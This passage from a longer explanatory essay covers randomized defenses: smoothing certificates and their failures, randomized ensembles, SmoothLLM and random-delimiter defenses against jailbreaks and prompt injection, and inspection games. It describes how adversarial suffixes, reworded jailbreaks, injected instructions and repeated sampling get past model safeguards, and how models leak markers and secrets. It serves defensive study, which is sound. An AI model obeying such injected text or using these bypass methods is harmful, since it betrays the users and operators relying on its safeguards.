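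The guarantee can also fail with an honest random number generator, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer's noise values are always multiples of 0.01. A brightness value of 0.500 plus noise then always has a 0 in the third decimal place, and 0.503 plus noise never does. A base classifier that checks only whether that digit is 0 can label every noisy copy of the first image "cat" and every noisy copy of the second "dog". With 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5, the formula certifies a radius of 1.9 around the first image, although the label changes 0.003 away. The formula relies on the two sets of copies overlapping almost completely, but on this computer they don't overlap at all.

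Real computers round much more finely, but Voráček and Hein showed that rounding can still produce false certificates. In their simplest example, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although a point only 0.8 away received a different label. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10. They built these classifiers to exploit the rounding, so the results aren't evidence that ordinary networks do the same. But the theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier, and with rounded noise it doesn't.

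Their repair keeps the low-order digits from the base classifier by giving it only values on a fixed grid. It draws each value with the probability that true Gaussian noise, rounded to the grid, would give it. The rounding comes after the noise and is the same for every copy, so the original proof applies. The method needs only a source of fair coin flips and runs about as fast as ordinary smoothing.

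### Certificates without noise

Some defenders avoid sampling by building networks whose output can't change much when the input changes slightly. A network's *Lipschitz constant* is the most that its output can change per unit of distance in the input. Suppose a network with a constant of 1 answers "cat" for positive scores and "dog" for negative ones. If a picture scores 0.7, moving it by a distance of less than 0.7 can't change the answer. This certificate takes a single run of the network, and it can't be false because of an unlucky random sample.

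It is hard to build such a network that also classifies well. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually too large to be useful. With 50 layers of constant 1.5, the bound is about 640 million, so the certified radius is practically zero. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead use layers that rotate or reflect their input, which preserves distances, and other steps that never increase them. They trained networks with up to two billion parameters this way.

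On ImageNet, their best model for a radius of 1 had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier model, and classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. The diffusion method at σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 52.4% and classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 0.14, a separately trained model had a certified accuracy of 41.2%, while Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 copies.

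The gap is much narrower on small images. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt model, trained with extra generated images, had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42 and classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly. The diffusion method at σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 57.0% at a somewhat larger radius of 0.5 and classified 86.6% of unaltered images correctly, but it needed 10,000 runs per image, compared with one for LipNeXt.

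Other exact methods track the range of possible values through each layer of an existing network. They take too much time and memory for large models and work only with certain kinds of network.

### Is a certified answer a safe one?

A certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same within a given radius, not that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers often blur this difference by describing the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label, and the original label may already be wrong. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input. Smoothing certifies its answer everywhere, but the answer is useless because it is always the same.

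An image that someone has already altered can also get a certificate. Suppose an attacker moves a photograph of a cat by 1.5, and the smoothed classifier labels the result "dog" with a certified radius of 0.6. The certificate is true, since every image within 0.6 of the altered one also gets the label "dog", but the original photograph lies outside that radius. Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", especially for users who take the word "guarantee" at face value and skip other precautions. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal.

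Zargarbashi and colleagues' description of the certificate answers part of this objection. If the attacker can move an image by at most 1, and the image the classifier receives has a certified radius above 1, then the original lies inside that radius and would have received the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the attack didn't cause the error. In the cat example, a defender who expected moves of up to 1.5 would have rejected the image because its certified radius was only 0.6. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for attackers who stay within a known limit.

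The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a defender can rely on that limit. A server can enforce a limit of ten password guesses because it receives every guess, but a classifier receives only the altered image, so it can't measure how far that image is from the original. Changes well beyond the limit can also be hard for people to notice, although the limit is usually justified by assuming they would be visible. For example, changing every value in an ImageNet picture by 8 levels is hard to notice and covers a distance of 12.2, several times any radius in the table.

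Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers. An attacker who sees a certified radius of 0.6 knows that searching within it is pointless and can start farther out. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, which makes sense for a service that keeps its network private. But an attacker who has the weights, as we should assume under Kerckhoffs's principle, can calculate the certificates himself. The guarantee inside the radius holds whether or not the attacker knows the certificate.

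The difference between consistency and correctness matters more when a system's answers are whole sentences. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that answer questions about pictures. The method adds noise to the picture but not the text, and another language model judges whether each answer is harmful. If most answers are harmless, a certificate can guarantee that no small change to the picture will make most of them harmful. The certificate covers the majority verdict, so a particular reply can still be harmful.

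The judge also makes mistakes. Seferis and colleagues prove that the vote count is still a valid lower bound as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it errs at the same rate on harmful and harmless answers. Suppose instead that the judge never flags a harmless answer but misses 10% of harmful ones. If 45% of a model's answers are harmless, the judge will approve 45% + 5.5% = 50.5% of all answers. With enough samples, the procedure would then certify that most answers are harmless when only 45% are.

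## Can picking a classifier at random beat the best single classifier?

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. A *randomized ensemble* needs less computation per image. The defender trains several networks and draws one at random to label each image, so the attacker doesn't know which network to fool.

Suppose images lie along a line, with a photograph of a cat at position 0, and the attacker can move it by at most 1 in either direction. Network A answers "dog" for everything left of −1/2, network B answers "dog" for everything right of 1/2, and both otherwise answer "cat". If the defender always uses the same network, the attacker always wins, by moving the cat to −1 against A or to 1 against B. If she tosses a coin to choose a network for each image, he can win only half the time, as in the game of the guard and the two gates. Even though he knows about the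 coin, no move fools both networks.

The usual score for such comparisons is the *adversarial risk*, the error rate when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. For a classifier *h* and an attacker who can move an image *x* by at most ε, it is

*R*(*h*) = E[max P(*h*(*x*′) is wrong)]

The maximum is over every image *x*′ within ε of *x*, and E is the average over all images *x*. The attacker chooses *x*′ knowing the probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn. If he knew that too, the mixture's risk would equal the average risk of its members.

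Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example that has the same result but includes both classes. Half the images are cats at 0, a quarter are dogs at −1 and a quarter are dogs at 1. The attacker can move every dog to 0, where both networks answer "cat". Under attack, A and B each misclassify every image, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. The coin toss gets half the cats right and none of the dogs, so its risk is 3/4.

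### The argument for randomizing

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) claimed that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers outperforms it. For two classes, their argument is roughly as follows.

1. The defender chooses a classifier, and an attacker who knows it chooses one change for each image.
2. Changing images costs the attacker something, such as a small fee for each one. He therefore leaves an image alone if he can't get it across the boundary between "cat" and "dog".
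3. He moves every cat within reach of the boundary to the other side. The strip next to the boundary now contains no cats, so the defender does better to label it "dog".
4. Relabeling the strip moves the boundary, so the attacker changes his attack. No classifier and attack are ever best replies to each other.
5. Since every deterministic classifier has a weakness that another one lacks, the defender can do better by mixing them.

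The penalty on the attacker in the second step matters most. Without it, the attacker may as well push every image toward the boundary, and Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that a stable pair of classifier and attack can then exist. They call this case trivial because nobody can alter every image that a self-driving car's camera might see. But their score is the error rate minus the attacker's penalty, so a defender can improve it by making the attacker incur a larger penalty, without making fewer mistakes. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) shows that without the penalty, a deterministic classifier and an attack can always come as close as desired to being best replies to each other. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) proves that a deterministic classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk exists.

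Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty and let the attacker randomize as well. They proved that the minimax theorem holds for this game too, even though the game has infinitely many possible moves. In their example, if the attacker moves each cat left or right with equal probability, then A, B and every mixture of the two have a risk of 3/4.

The even mixture is therefore the best the defender can do with A and B. But a rule that labels every image "cat" gets only the dogs wrong, so its risk is 1/2.

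### A deterministic classifier that does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that, with two classes, for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one with the same or lower adversarial risk. They find it in a family of deterministic classifiers that they build from the randomized one.

1. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "dog" for image *x*.
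2. Choose a threshold α between 0 and 1, and answer "dog" whenever *h*(*x*) is above α. Each threshold gives one deterministic classifier.
3. If we draw α uniformly at random, *h*(*x*) is above it with probability *h*(*x*). A random threshold therefore answers "dog" exactly as often as the original classifier does.
4. An attacker with a picture of a cat looks for the image within reach that has the highest *h*(*x*). This is his best choice for every threshold, so learning α doesn't help him.
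5. The risk of the randomized classifier is therefore at least the average risk of the threshold classifiers, and one of them must be no worse than that average.

In the example, *h*(*x*) is 0 between −1/2 and 1/2, and 1/2 everywhere else. A threshold below 1/2 gives a rule that outputs "dog" if either network does, which has a risk of 1. A higher threshold gives a rule that outputs "dog" only if both networks do. They never both do, so this rule always outputs "cat" and has a risk of 1/2. The average of 1 and 1/2 is 3/4, the risk of the coin toss.

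The deterministic counterpart of a randomized ensemble is a weighted vote, though not always one decided by simple majority. The counterpart of a classifier that adds noise to its input is a form of randomized smoothing in which a label such as "dog" may need more or less than half the votes.

A single classifier that does at least as well as a mixture may lie outside the set the defender started with. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a small dataset where no classifier with a straight boundary has a risk below 1/3. Two classifiers achieve 1/3, and an even mixture of them achieves 1/4. They can also be combined into two deterministic rules, one that predicts positive when either classifier does and one that predicts positive only when both do. The risks of these rules must average 1/4, so at least one rule does as well as the mixture. But its boundary has a corner, so a defender limited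 to straight boundaries can't use it. If the defender's set contains the "either" and "both" combinations of its members, randomizing over a finite number of them gains nothing.

### Cats, dogs and foxes

The proof works only with two classes, because all images can then be ranked by how likely they are to be dogs. With three classes, a randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one.

Suppose the data consist of three equally likely pictures, of a cat, a dog and a fox. The attacker can turn any two into the same image, but cannot turn all three into the same image. (Three circles can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.) A deterministic classifier has to give one label to the image that the cat and the dog share, so the attacker can make it mislabel one of them. The same holds for the other two pairs, so the classifier can protect at most one picture and its risk is at least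 2/3. A randomized classifier can toss a coin between the two possible animals on each shared image, which gives every picture a 50% chance of being labeled correctly under attack and lowers the risk to 1/2.

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) studied when such gaps occur. In one example, five pictures of different classes form a ring, and each shares images only with its two neighbors. The best deterministic classifier protects two pictures that aren't neighbors, for a risk of 3/5, while a randomized one achieves 1/2. They prove that a gap requires one of three patterns of overlap, including rings of more than three pictures and groups like the cat, dog and fox. These patterns don't guarantee a gap. In a ring of four, a deterministic classifier can also achieve 1/2 by protecting two opposite pictures.

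The gap in risk between the best single classifier and the best random choice can come arbitrarily close to 1/2. If an adversary can perturb any two of ten pictures, each from a different class, into the same image, but no three, then a single classifier can protect only one picture, for a risk of 90%. Tossing a coin between the two possible classes reduces the risk to 50%.

These are artificial datasets. If the attacker can never turn pictures from two different classes into the same image, some deterministic classifier has a risk of 0. People can usually still recognize a photograph after changes of 8 brightness levels, which suggests that an attacker could make few real photographs from different classes identical. Trained networks still fail on many real photographs, so most of their errors probably come from poor training rather than from any limit on deterministic classifiers.

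### An attack that aimed between the networks

Pinot and colleagues also tested a randomized ensemble. They trained one network on adversarial examples, trained a second on images altered to fool the first, and picked between them at random. They reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

Their attack followed the averaged gradient, as in expectation over transformation, and could calculate the average exactly because there were only two networks. This approach works well when the randomized versions make the same mistakes, but it can fail badly when they don't. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already noted that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also showed that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general once the number of classifiers grows with the input size,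 so no known fast method always works.

Suppose the attacker can move an image a distance of up to 1. Network A fails once the image is 0.8 to the east, and network B fails once it is 0.8 to the north. The average of the two networks' gradients points northeast, and a move of 1 in that direction takes the image only 0.71 east and 0.71 north, so neither network fails. Moving it straight east succeeds whenever the defender picks A.

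Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that the averaging attack can miss a change that would succeed, and designed an attack called ARC to replace it. ARC takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one that the defender picks most often. For each one, it estimates where the nearest boundary lies, pushes the image across, and keeps the push unless the ensemble's accuracy rises. They proved that if the networks have straight boundaries, ARC always fools at least one of them when that is possible.

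The table shows accuracy under attack, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

| Randomized ensemble | Test images | One adversarially trained network | Ensemble, averaging attack | Ensemble, ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two networks, method of Pinot and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Two networks, method of Pinot and colleagues | ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |
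| Three networks trained to differ | CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 43.4% | 14.9% |

Under the ARC attack, both two-network ensembles did worse than the single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of picking each network, and always using the first one worked best. Restarting the averaging attack from ten random points didn't make it stronger, because the change to the input with the highest average loss need not be one that fools a network.

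The three networks in the last row seemed to have different weaknesses, since each kept about 87% accuracy on images altered to fool one of the others. But the attacks that produced those images targeted only one network at a time. An image that any of the three networks classifies correctly counts as at least a third of a correct answer in the ensemble's accuracy, so an accuracy of 14.9% means that ARC fooled all three at once on at least 55% of the images.

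### When a random pick is worth it

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two networks helps. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be their adversarial risks, and let *d* be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same change. The even mixture has a risk of

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *d*)/2

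The mixture beats both networks if *d* is larger than the difference between *r*₁ and *r*₂. Otherwise the defender should always use the better network. For example, if the risks are 50% and 54% and *d* is 10%, the mixture's risk is 47%. If the second network's risk is 65% instead, the mixture's risk rises to 52.5%, so the first network alone is better.

An uneven mixture is never better than both of these options. On the images that count toward *d*, the attacker targets whichever network the defender picks more often, so an even mixture is best. On all other images, the risk changes linearly with the probabilities. The total risk is therefore lowest with either an even mixture or a single network. Pinot and colleagues' method picked the first network about 90% of the time because that scored best against the averaging attack. That mixture can't be the only best choice against an attacker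 who always finds the worst change, so this result was a sign that the attack was too weak.

The second network in that ensemble also had an adversarial risk of 100%. The first had about 54% on CIFAR-10, so mixing would help only if *d* were above 46%. This means that for at least five out of six images where the attacker could fool the first network, no single change could fool both.

Such a large *d* is hard to achieve because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which altered texts that always fooled one classifier also fooled two others with different designs 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. An even mixture of the first and third classifiers would still get about 95% of those texts wrong. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives more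 hopeful results for combining models. It proves that the failure rate of a majority vote falls exponentially as the number of models grows if their failures are independent, and it gives similar bounds for weakly related failures. With independent failures, a majority vote of 21 models that each fail 30% of the time would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But an attacker who targets the whole group looks for changes that make the models fail together, as ARC did.

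The main practical advantage of a randomized ensemble is that it takes less computation. Its deterministic counterpart may be a vote, which runs every network on every image, while a random pick runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that a leading method for building robust voting ensembles takes about four times as much computation as a single network. They designed a training method for randomized ensembles that roughly matches the robustness of voting with a fraction of that computation. However, their comparison shows that one larger adversarially trained network can match the voting ensemble for the same computation.

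The theorem for two classes also doesn't help train a good classifier. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) explains that, of the two main methods, adversarial training protects only against the kinds of attack its designers anticipated, and heavy smoothing greatly reduces accuracy unless the classifier has a straight boundary. With more than two classes, the best deterministic classifier can be hard to find even for a small, fully known dataset. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) reduce the search to a packing problem that is hard in general, whereas linear programming finds the best randomized classifier efficiently. A defender might therefore have a good mixture and no practical way to find a deterministic classifier that matches it.

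For classifiers that add noise to their inputs, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness while keeping the performance. This is useful if the attacker can resubmit an image, because adversarial risk measures only one attempt. For example, the mixture of the two networks with risks of 50% and 54% has a risk of 47%. But if the service draws a new network for each submission, an attacker with unlimited tries will eventually succeed on every image where they can fool either network. That is at least 54% of images, compared with 50% if the defender always uses the first network.

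## Do random changes to prompts protect language models?

Image classifiers pick from a fixed list of labels, but language models write whole replies. Developers train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and attackers can get around that training in two ways. In a *jailbreak*, the user words a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else.

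Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, trace the second problem to the fact that models receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document as one stream of text. The model can't reliably tell which part came from whom, so it may not be able to tell whether an instruction to transfer fifty dollars is a legitimate request from the account's owner or an attack in a document.

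Researchers have tried making random changes to the whole prompt to break the attacker's text, and putting random markers around text that the model shouldn't obey.

### Voting on damaged copies

Some jailbreaks add a string of seemingly meaningless characters to the end of a harmful request. Programs find these suffixes by trial and error. GCG, a common program, needs about 256,000 queries per suffix. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SmoothLLM* that these suffixes are fragile. GCG's suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two openly available models. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters cut these rates to below 1% for some kinds of change.

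Their defense, SmoothLLM, works as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt, typically no more than 20.
2. In each copy, replace a randomly chosen share of the characters with random ones. The changes can fall anywhere, since the defender doesn't know whether the prompt has a suffix or where it starts.
3. Have the model answer every copy.
4. Have an automatic judge decide whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
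5. Take the majority verdict, and return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with it.

Let α be the probability that the model's answer to one damaged copy is not a jailbreak. The defense succeeds if at least half of the *N* answers are safe, which has probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*)

Here *t* runs from *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. With ten copies, an α of 80% gives a 99.4% chance of success, but an α of 30% gives only 15%.

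To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it always fails once *k* or more of its characters have changed. Then α is the chance that the random changes hit the suffix at least *k* times. In their tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix on average. If *k* is 5, α is about 99%, and the chance that the attack wins the vote among ten copies is below one in a billion.

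The certificate for images covers every change within a given distance, so it needs no such assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM's formula depends on how well the attacker's text still works when damaged, and the attacker chooses that text.

### Attacks that survive the damage

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on the same two models and concluded that it "rarely holds in practice". The attack success rate falls gradually as more characters change. Their fitted curve for one kind of change on Llama 2 gives 5.8% after five changed characters and 4.4% after six, and never falls below 1.3%.

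They therefore propose a weaker assumption, that after *k* changes to the suffix the attack still works with probability at most ε. In their example, *k* is 6, ε is 5%, and the defender changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. This makes α at least 93%, so the defense loses a vote among ten copies about once in 50,000 times.

That figure is right only if every suffix fails at least 95% of the time. The fitted curve is an average over many suffixes, and it might level off at 1.3% because 1.3% of them survive any amount of damage. Ten copies would not stop those suffixes, which are the ones an attacker would keep. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense, and they tested only small models from 2023.

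Jailbreaks written in ordinary language are less likely to fail when a few characters change, since a persuasive paragraph with a few typos is still persuasive. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, produces prompts of this kind. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. An injected instruction in plain English would probably still work after such changes too.

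Changing more characters is a poor solution because the model also has to answer harmless questions from damaged copies. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier damage, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which some judges mistakenly count as a jailbreak because it isn't a refusal.

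Later methods change the wording and try to keep the meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes voting over reworded copies. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* that such rewording preserves helpfulness but often fails to stop harmful requests, while SmoothLLM tends to refuse harmless ones. They combine the two approaches by damaging each copy and then repairing it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing.

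Lin and colleagues also prove a general result for defenses that vote. The vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2*N*))

For the defense to have a 95% chance of success, α, the chance that it works on a single copy, must be at least 89% with ten copies or 62% with a hundred. The paper calls its defense guaranteed, but the theorem only gives the vote's chance of success for a given α. It doesn't show that α is high for a new attack. If an attacker finds a prompt with α below 1/2, adding copies makes the attack more likely to succeed.

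### A new marker for every request

The simplest defense against prompt injection is to put a marker before and after the document and tell the model to ignore any instructions in between. In tests by Hines and colleagues on GPT-3.5, this halved the attack success rate, which had been about 60%. Putting a special symbol between all the document's words, so that no part of it looks like ordinary instructions, lowered the rate to 3.1% when the task was to write a summary. However, all 1,000 test documents used variations of one simple attack, which asked the model to reply with a single keyword.

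An attacker who knows the closing marker can copy it into a document, so the rest of the attacker's text appears to come from the developer. Hines and colleagues advise developers to assume their instructions have leaked and to choose a new random marker before each call to the model. If the marker is five symbols from a set of 30, there are about 24 million possibilities, so a blind guess almost never works.

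The marker has to stay secret only until the attacker can no longer change the text that the model will read. An attacker who wrote a web page last week can't have known a marker that the system drew today. Once the model has replied, the marker can become public if the system never reuses it, just as a leaked memory layout is useless after the next re-randomization. But an agent that reads several pages in a row should draw a new marker for each, because one page might get the model to reveal the marker to whoever controls the next.

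Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, pick a pair of markers at random from a list for each request, and can vary the wording of the instructions as well. If the list has *n* pairs and the attacker knows all of them, his chance of success is

1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *P*

where *P* is the chance that the attack works even though he guessed the wrong marker. With 100 pairs and a *P* of 5%, he succeeds 5.95% of the time. A longer list shrinks the first term, but it can't bring the total below *P*.

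Wang and colleagues tried 1,200 attack texts five times each on an agent that summarizes what users send it. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. On Llama, role-play attacks succeeded 33% of the time. The success rate also depended on the wording around the markers. In an earlier test on GPT-3.5 with the same list of markers, it ranged from 21% to 95% across five versions of the instructions.

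A fixed list is also weak because an attacker who sees one pair in a reply can keep using it until the system picks that pair again. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the list of 84 pairs with a new 96-bit marker for every request. The table shows how often some of the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Attack | Markers from a fixed list | New marker for each request |
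| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | Disguised spelling and an urgent tone | 88% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Disguised spelling and an urgent tone | 45% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 | Instructions split into pieces | 87% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 | Several techniques combined | 40% | 20% |

The DeepSeek difference could be due to chance, and so could the one in the last row, which is based on 30 attempts per version. The large drop in the first row probably has little to do with secrecy, because the attack was a fixed text that didn't try to guess a marker, and no marker leaked in those runs. The new markers also look different from the old ones, which may have made the boundary clearer to the model.

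The same attack still succeeded 38% of the time, although the chance of guessing a 96-bit marker is about one in 10²⁹. The attack gets the model to follow instructions inside the markers, so the attacker doesn't need to know them. *LTBD* (2026) makes the general point that separating instructions from data doesn't ensure that a model respects the boundary. The model also can't be trusted to keep the marker secret. When an attack told it to repeat the boundary text, it complied every time in both versions.

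Some defenses mark the boundary without any secret. *StruQ* (2024) uses reserved symbols and filters them out of incoming text, so attackers can't insert them even if they know exactly what they are. It also trains the model to take instructions only from the proper section, and the defense still depends on how well that training works.

Recent evaluations suggest that this dependence on the model is the main weakness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defense setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret in their instructions. The only defense that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks,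 was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it. Such a filter could also catch a model repeating its marker, but a filter that recognizes every harmful action an injected instruction might cause is harder to write.

Many published success rates come from attacks that don't adapt in this way. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that a defense that does well against fixed attack texts can fail once the attacker revises the text based on the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found all of them vulnerable.

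### Asking again

Language models also make their own random choices. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the system usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. The same request can therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, so an attacker can keep asking.

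Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested Llama 2 on 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Asked once, the model refused all 50. They then repeated each request 100 times, with identical wording, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request. A stricter judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted at least one for half of the requests.

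The two judges can disagree much more than this. In the same study, attacks that translate requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time according to the first judge and 2.7% according to the second. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to these attacks and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Such errors add up when an attack is repeated. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 tries each.

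The usual formula for retries may not apply here, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If all 50 requests had been equally hard, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would mean about 0.7% per try. The same rate could also occur if half the requests succeed fairly often and the other half never do, in which case further tries would gain nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting success rates both per attempt and in total.

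At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should get the same reply every time. But real systems still vary somewhat, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes, and an attacker can get a different reply by changing a word in the prompt.

SmoothLLM has the same problem because it draws new damaged copies for every submission. With ten copies and an α of 80%, a jailbreak gets through 0.6% of the time, so an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 47% chance of at least one success. If SmoothLLM reused the same random changes for identical prompts, exact repeats would no longer help, but the attacker could get new changes by adding a space. To limit the attacker's total chance of success, the operator has to limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending accounts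 that keep sending harmful requests.

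## Do random audits and surprise inspections deter people who adapt to them?

A user who can send a chatbot a hundred jailbreak attempts without penalty needs only one to succeed. A factory owner considering dumping waste can also try more than once, but the penalty for getting caught may exceed everything he gains from the times he succeeds. Tax authorities, safety regulators and police rely on such penalties because they can check only a few of the people who might break the rules. They try to make cheating not worth the risk for anyone.

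### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a firm gains 10 from a violation that nobody notices. If an inspector comes that day, the firm loses the gain and pays 90. When the probability of an inspection is *p*, the violation is worth on average

10 × (1 − *p*) − 90 × *p* = 10 − 100*p*

The average profit from cheating is zero when *p* is 10%, so at any higher rate, a firm that cares about its average profit does better to obey. The break-even rate is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. With a penalty of 40 it would be 20%, and with a penalty of 990 it would be 1%.

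The inspector benefits from publishing the 10% inspection rate, because a firm that believes the rate is 2% will cheat. She has to hide only the date of an inspection, and only until the firm can no longer undo what it did that day. She should also make a new random choice every morning about whether to inspect.

The calculation assumes that an inspector always finds the violation when she comes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) generalizes the game so that she finds it with probability λ. In our example, the violation is then worth 10 − 100*p*λ. If she finds half of all violations, she has to inspect 20% of the time to deter it. If she finds one in twenty, the violation still gains 5 on average even when she comes every day, so no inspection rate can deter it.

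### Sticking to the announced rate

Suppose an inspection costs a regulator 1, an undetected violation costs her 20, and a violation she catches does no lasting harm. If every firm obeys, she saves money by not inspecting, but then firms will start to cheat.

If the inspector can't commit to a strategy in advance, the only stable outcome is that both sides choose at random, like the rock-paper-scissors player. She inspects 10% of the time, and the firm cheats 5% of the time. At that rate of cheating, not inspecting costs her an average of 5% × 20 = 1, the same as inspecting, so she has no reason to change. A higher penalty doesn't reduce cheating in this game. If it rises to 190, she inspects 5% of the time instead of 10%, and the firm still cheats 5% of the time.

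The inspector does much better if she can publicly commit to an inspection rate just above 10%. The firm then obeys every day, and her average daily cost falls from 1 to about 0.1. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership and argues that it suits inspections naturally. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives one reason, which is that a firm with a legal duty to obey can't make a matching announcement that it will sometimes break the law.

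The randomized checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport are based on a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a strategy before the other acts. In the security version, the defender chooses how often to guard each target, and the attacker can study the patrols for as long as he likes before choosing a target.

Suppose a dog team can cover one of three terminals each day, and a successful attack on them would be worth 6, 3 and 2 to the attacker. The best plan is to cover the first terminal two days in three, the second terminal one day in three, and the third never. An attack is then worth, on average, 6 × 1/3 = 2 at the first terminal, 3 × 2/3 = 2 at the second, and 2 at the third. Patrolling the third terminal would waste time, because even unguarded it is no more attractive to the attacker than the other two. ARMOR, the program that the airport began using in 2007, solved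 larger problems of this type and allowed for several kinds of attacker.

As with the guard at the two gates, this works only if the attacker doesn't see the dogs before he chooses. If he can walk through the terminals that morning and attack the best one without a patrol, he averages 4 instead of 2. The plan also depends on the defender's estimate of how much the attacker values each terminal. If the third terminal is actually worth 5 to him, he attacks it and gains 5, while a plan based on the correct values would have limited him to about 2.9. Attacks on airports are so rare that counting them can't show whether the patrols deter anyone.

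### A quota that the other side can count

Many inspectors have a fixed number of visits to spread over a year. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied this problem in the early 1960s with arms control in mind. In his game, the inspected side sees every visit and knows how many are left.

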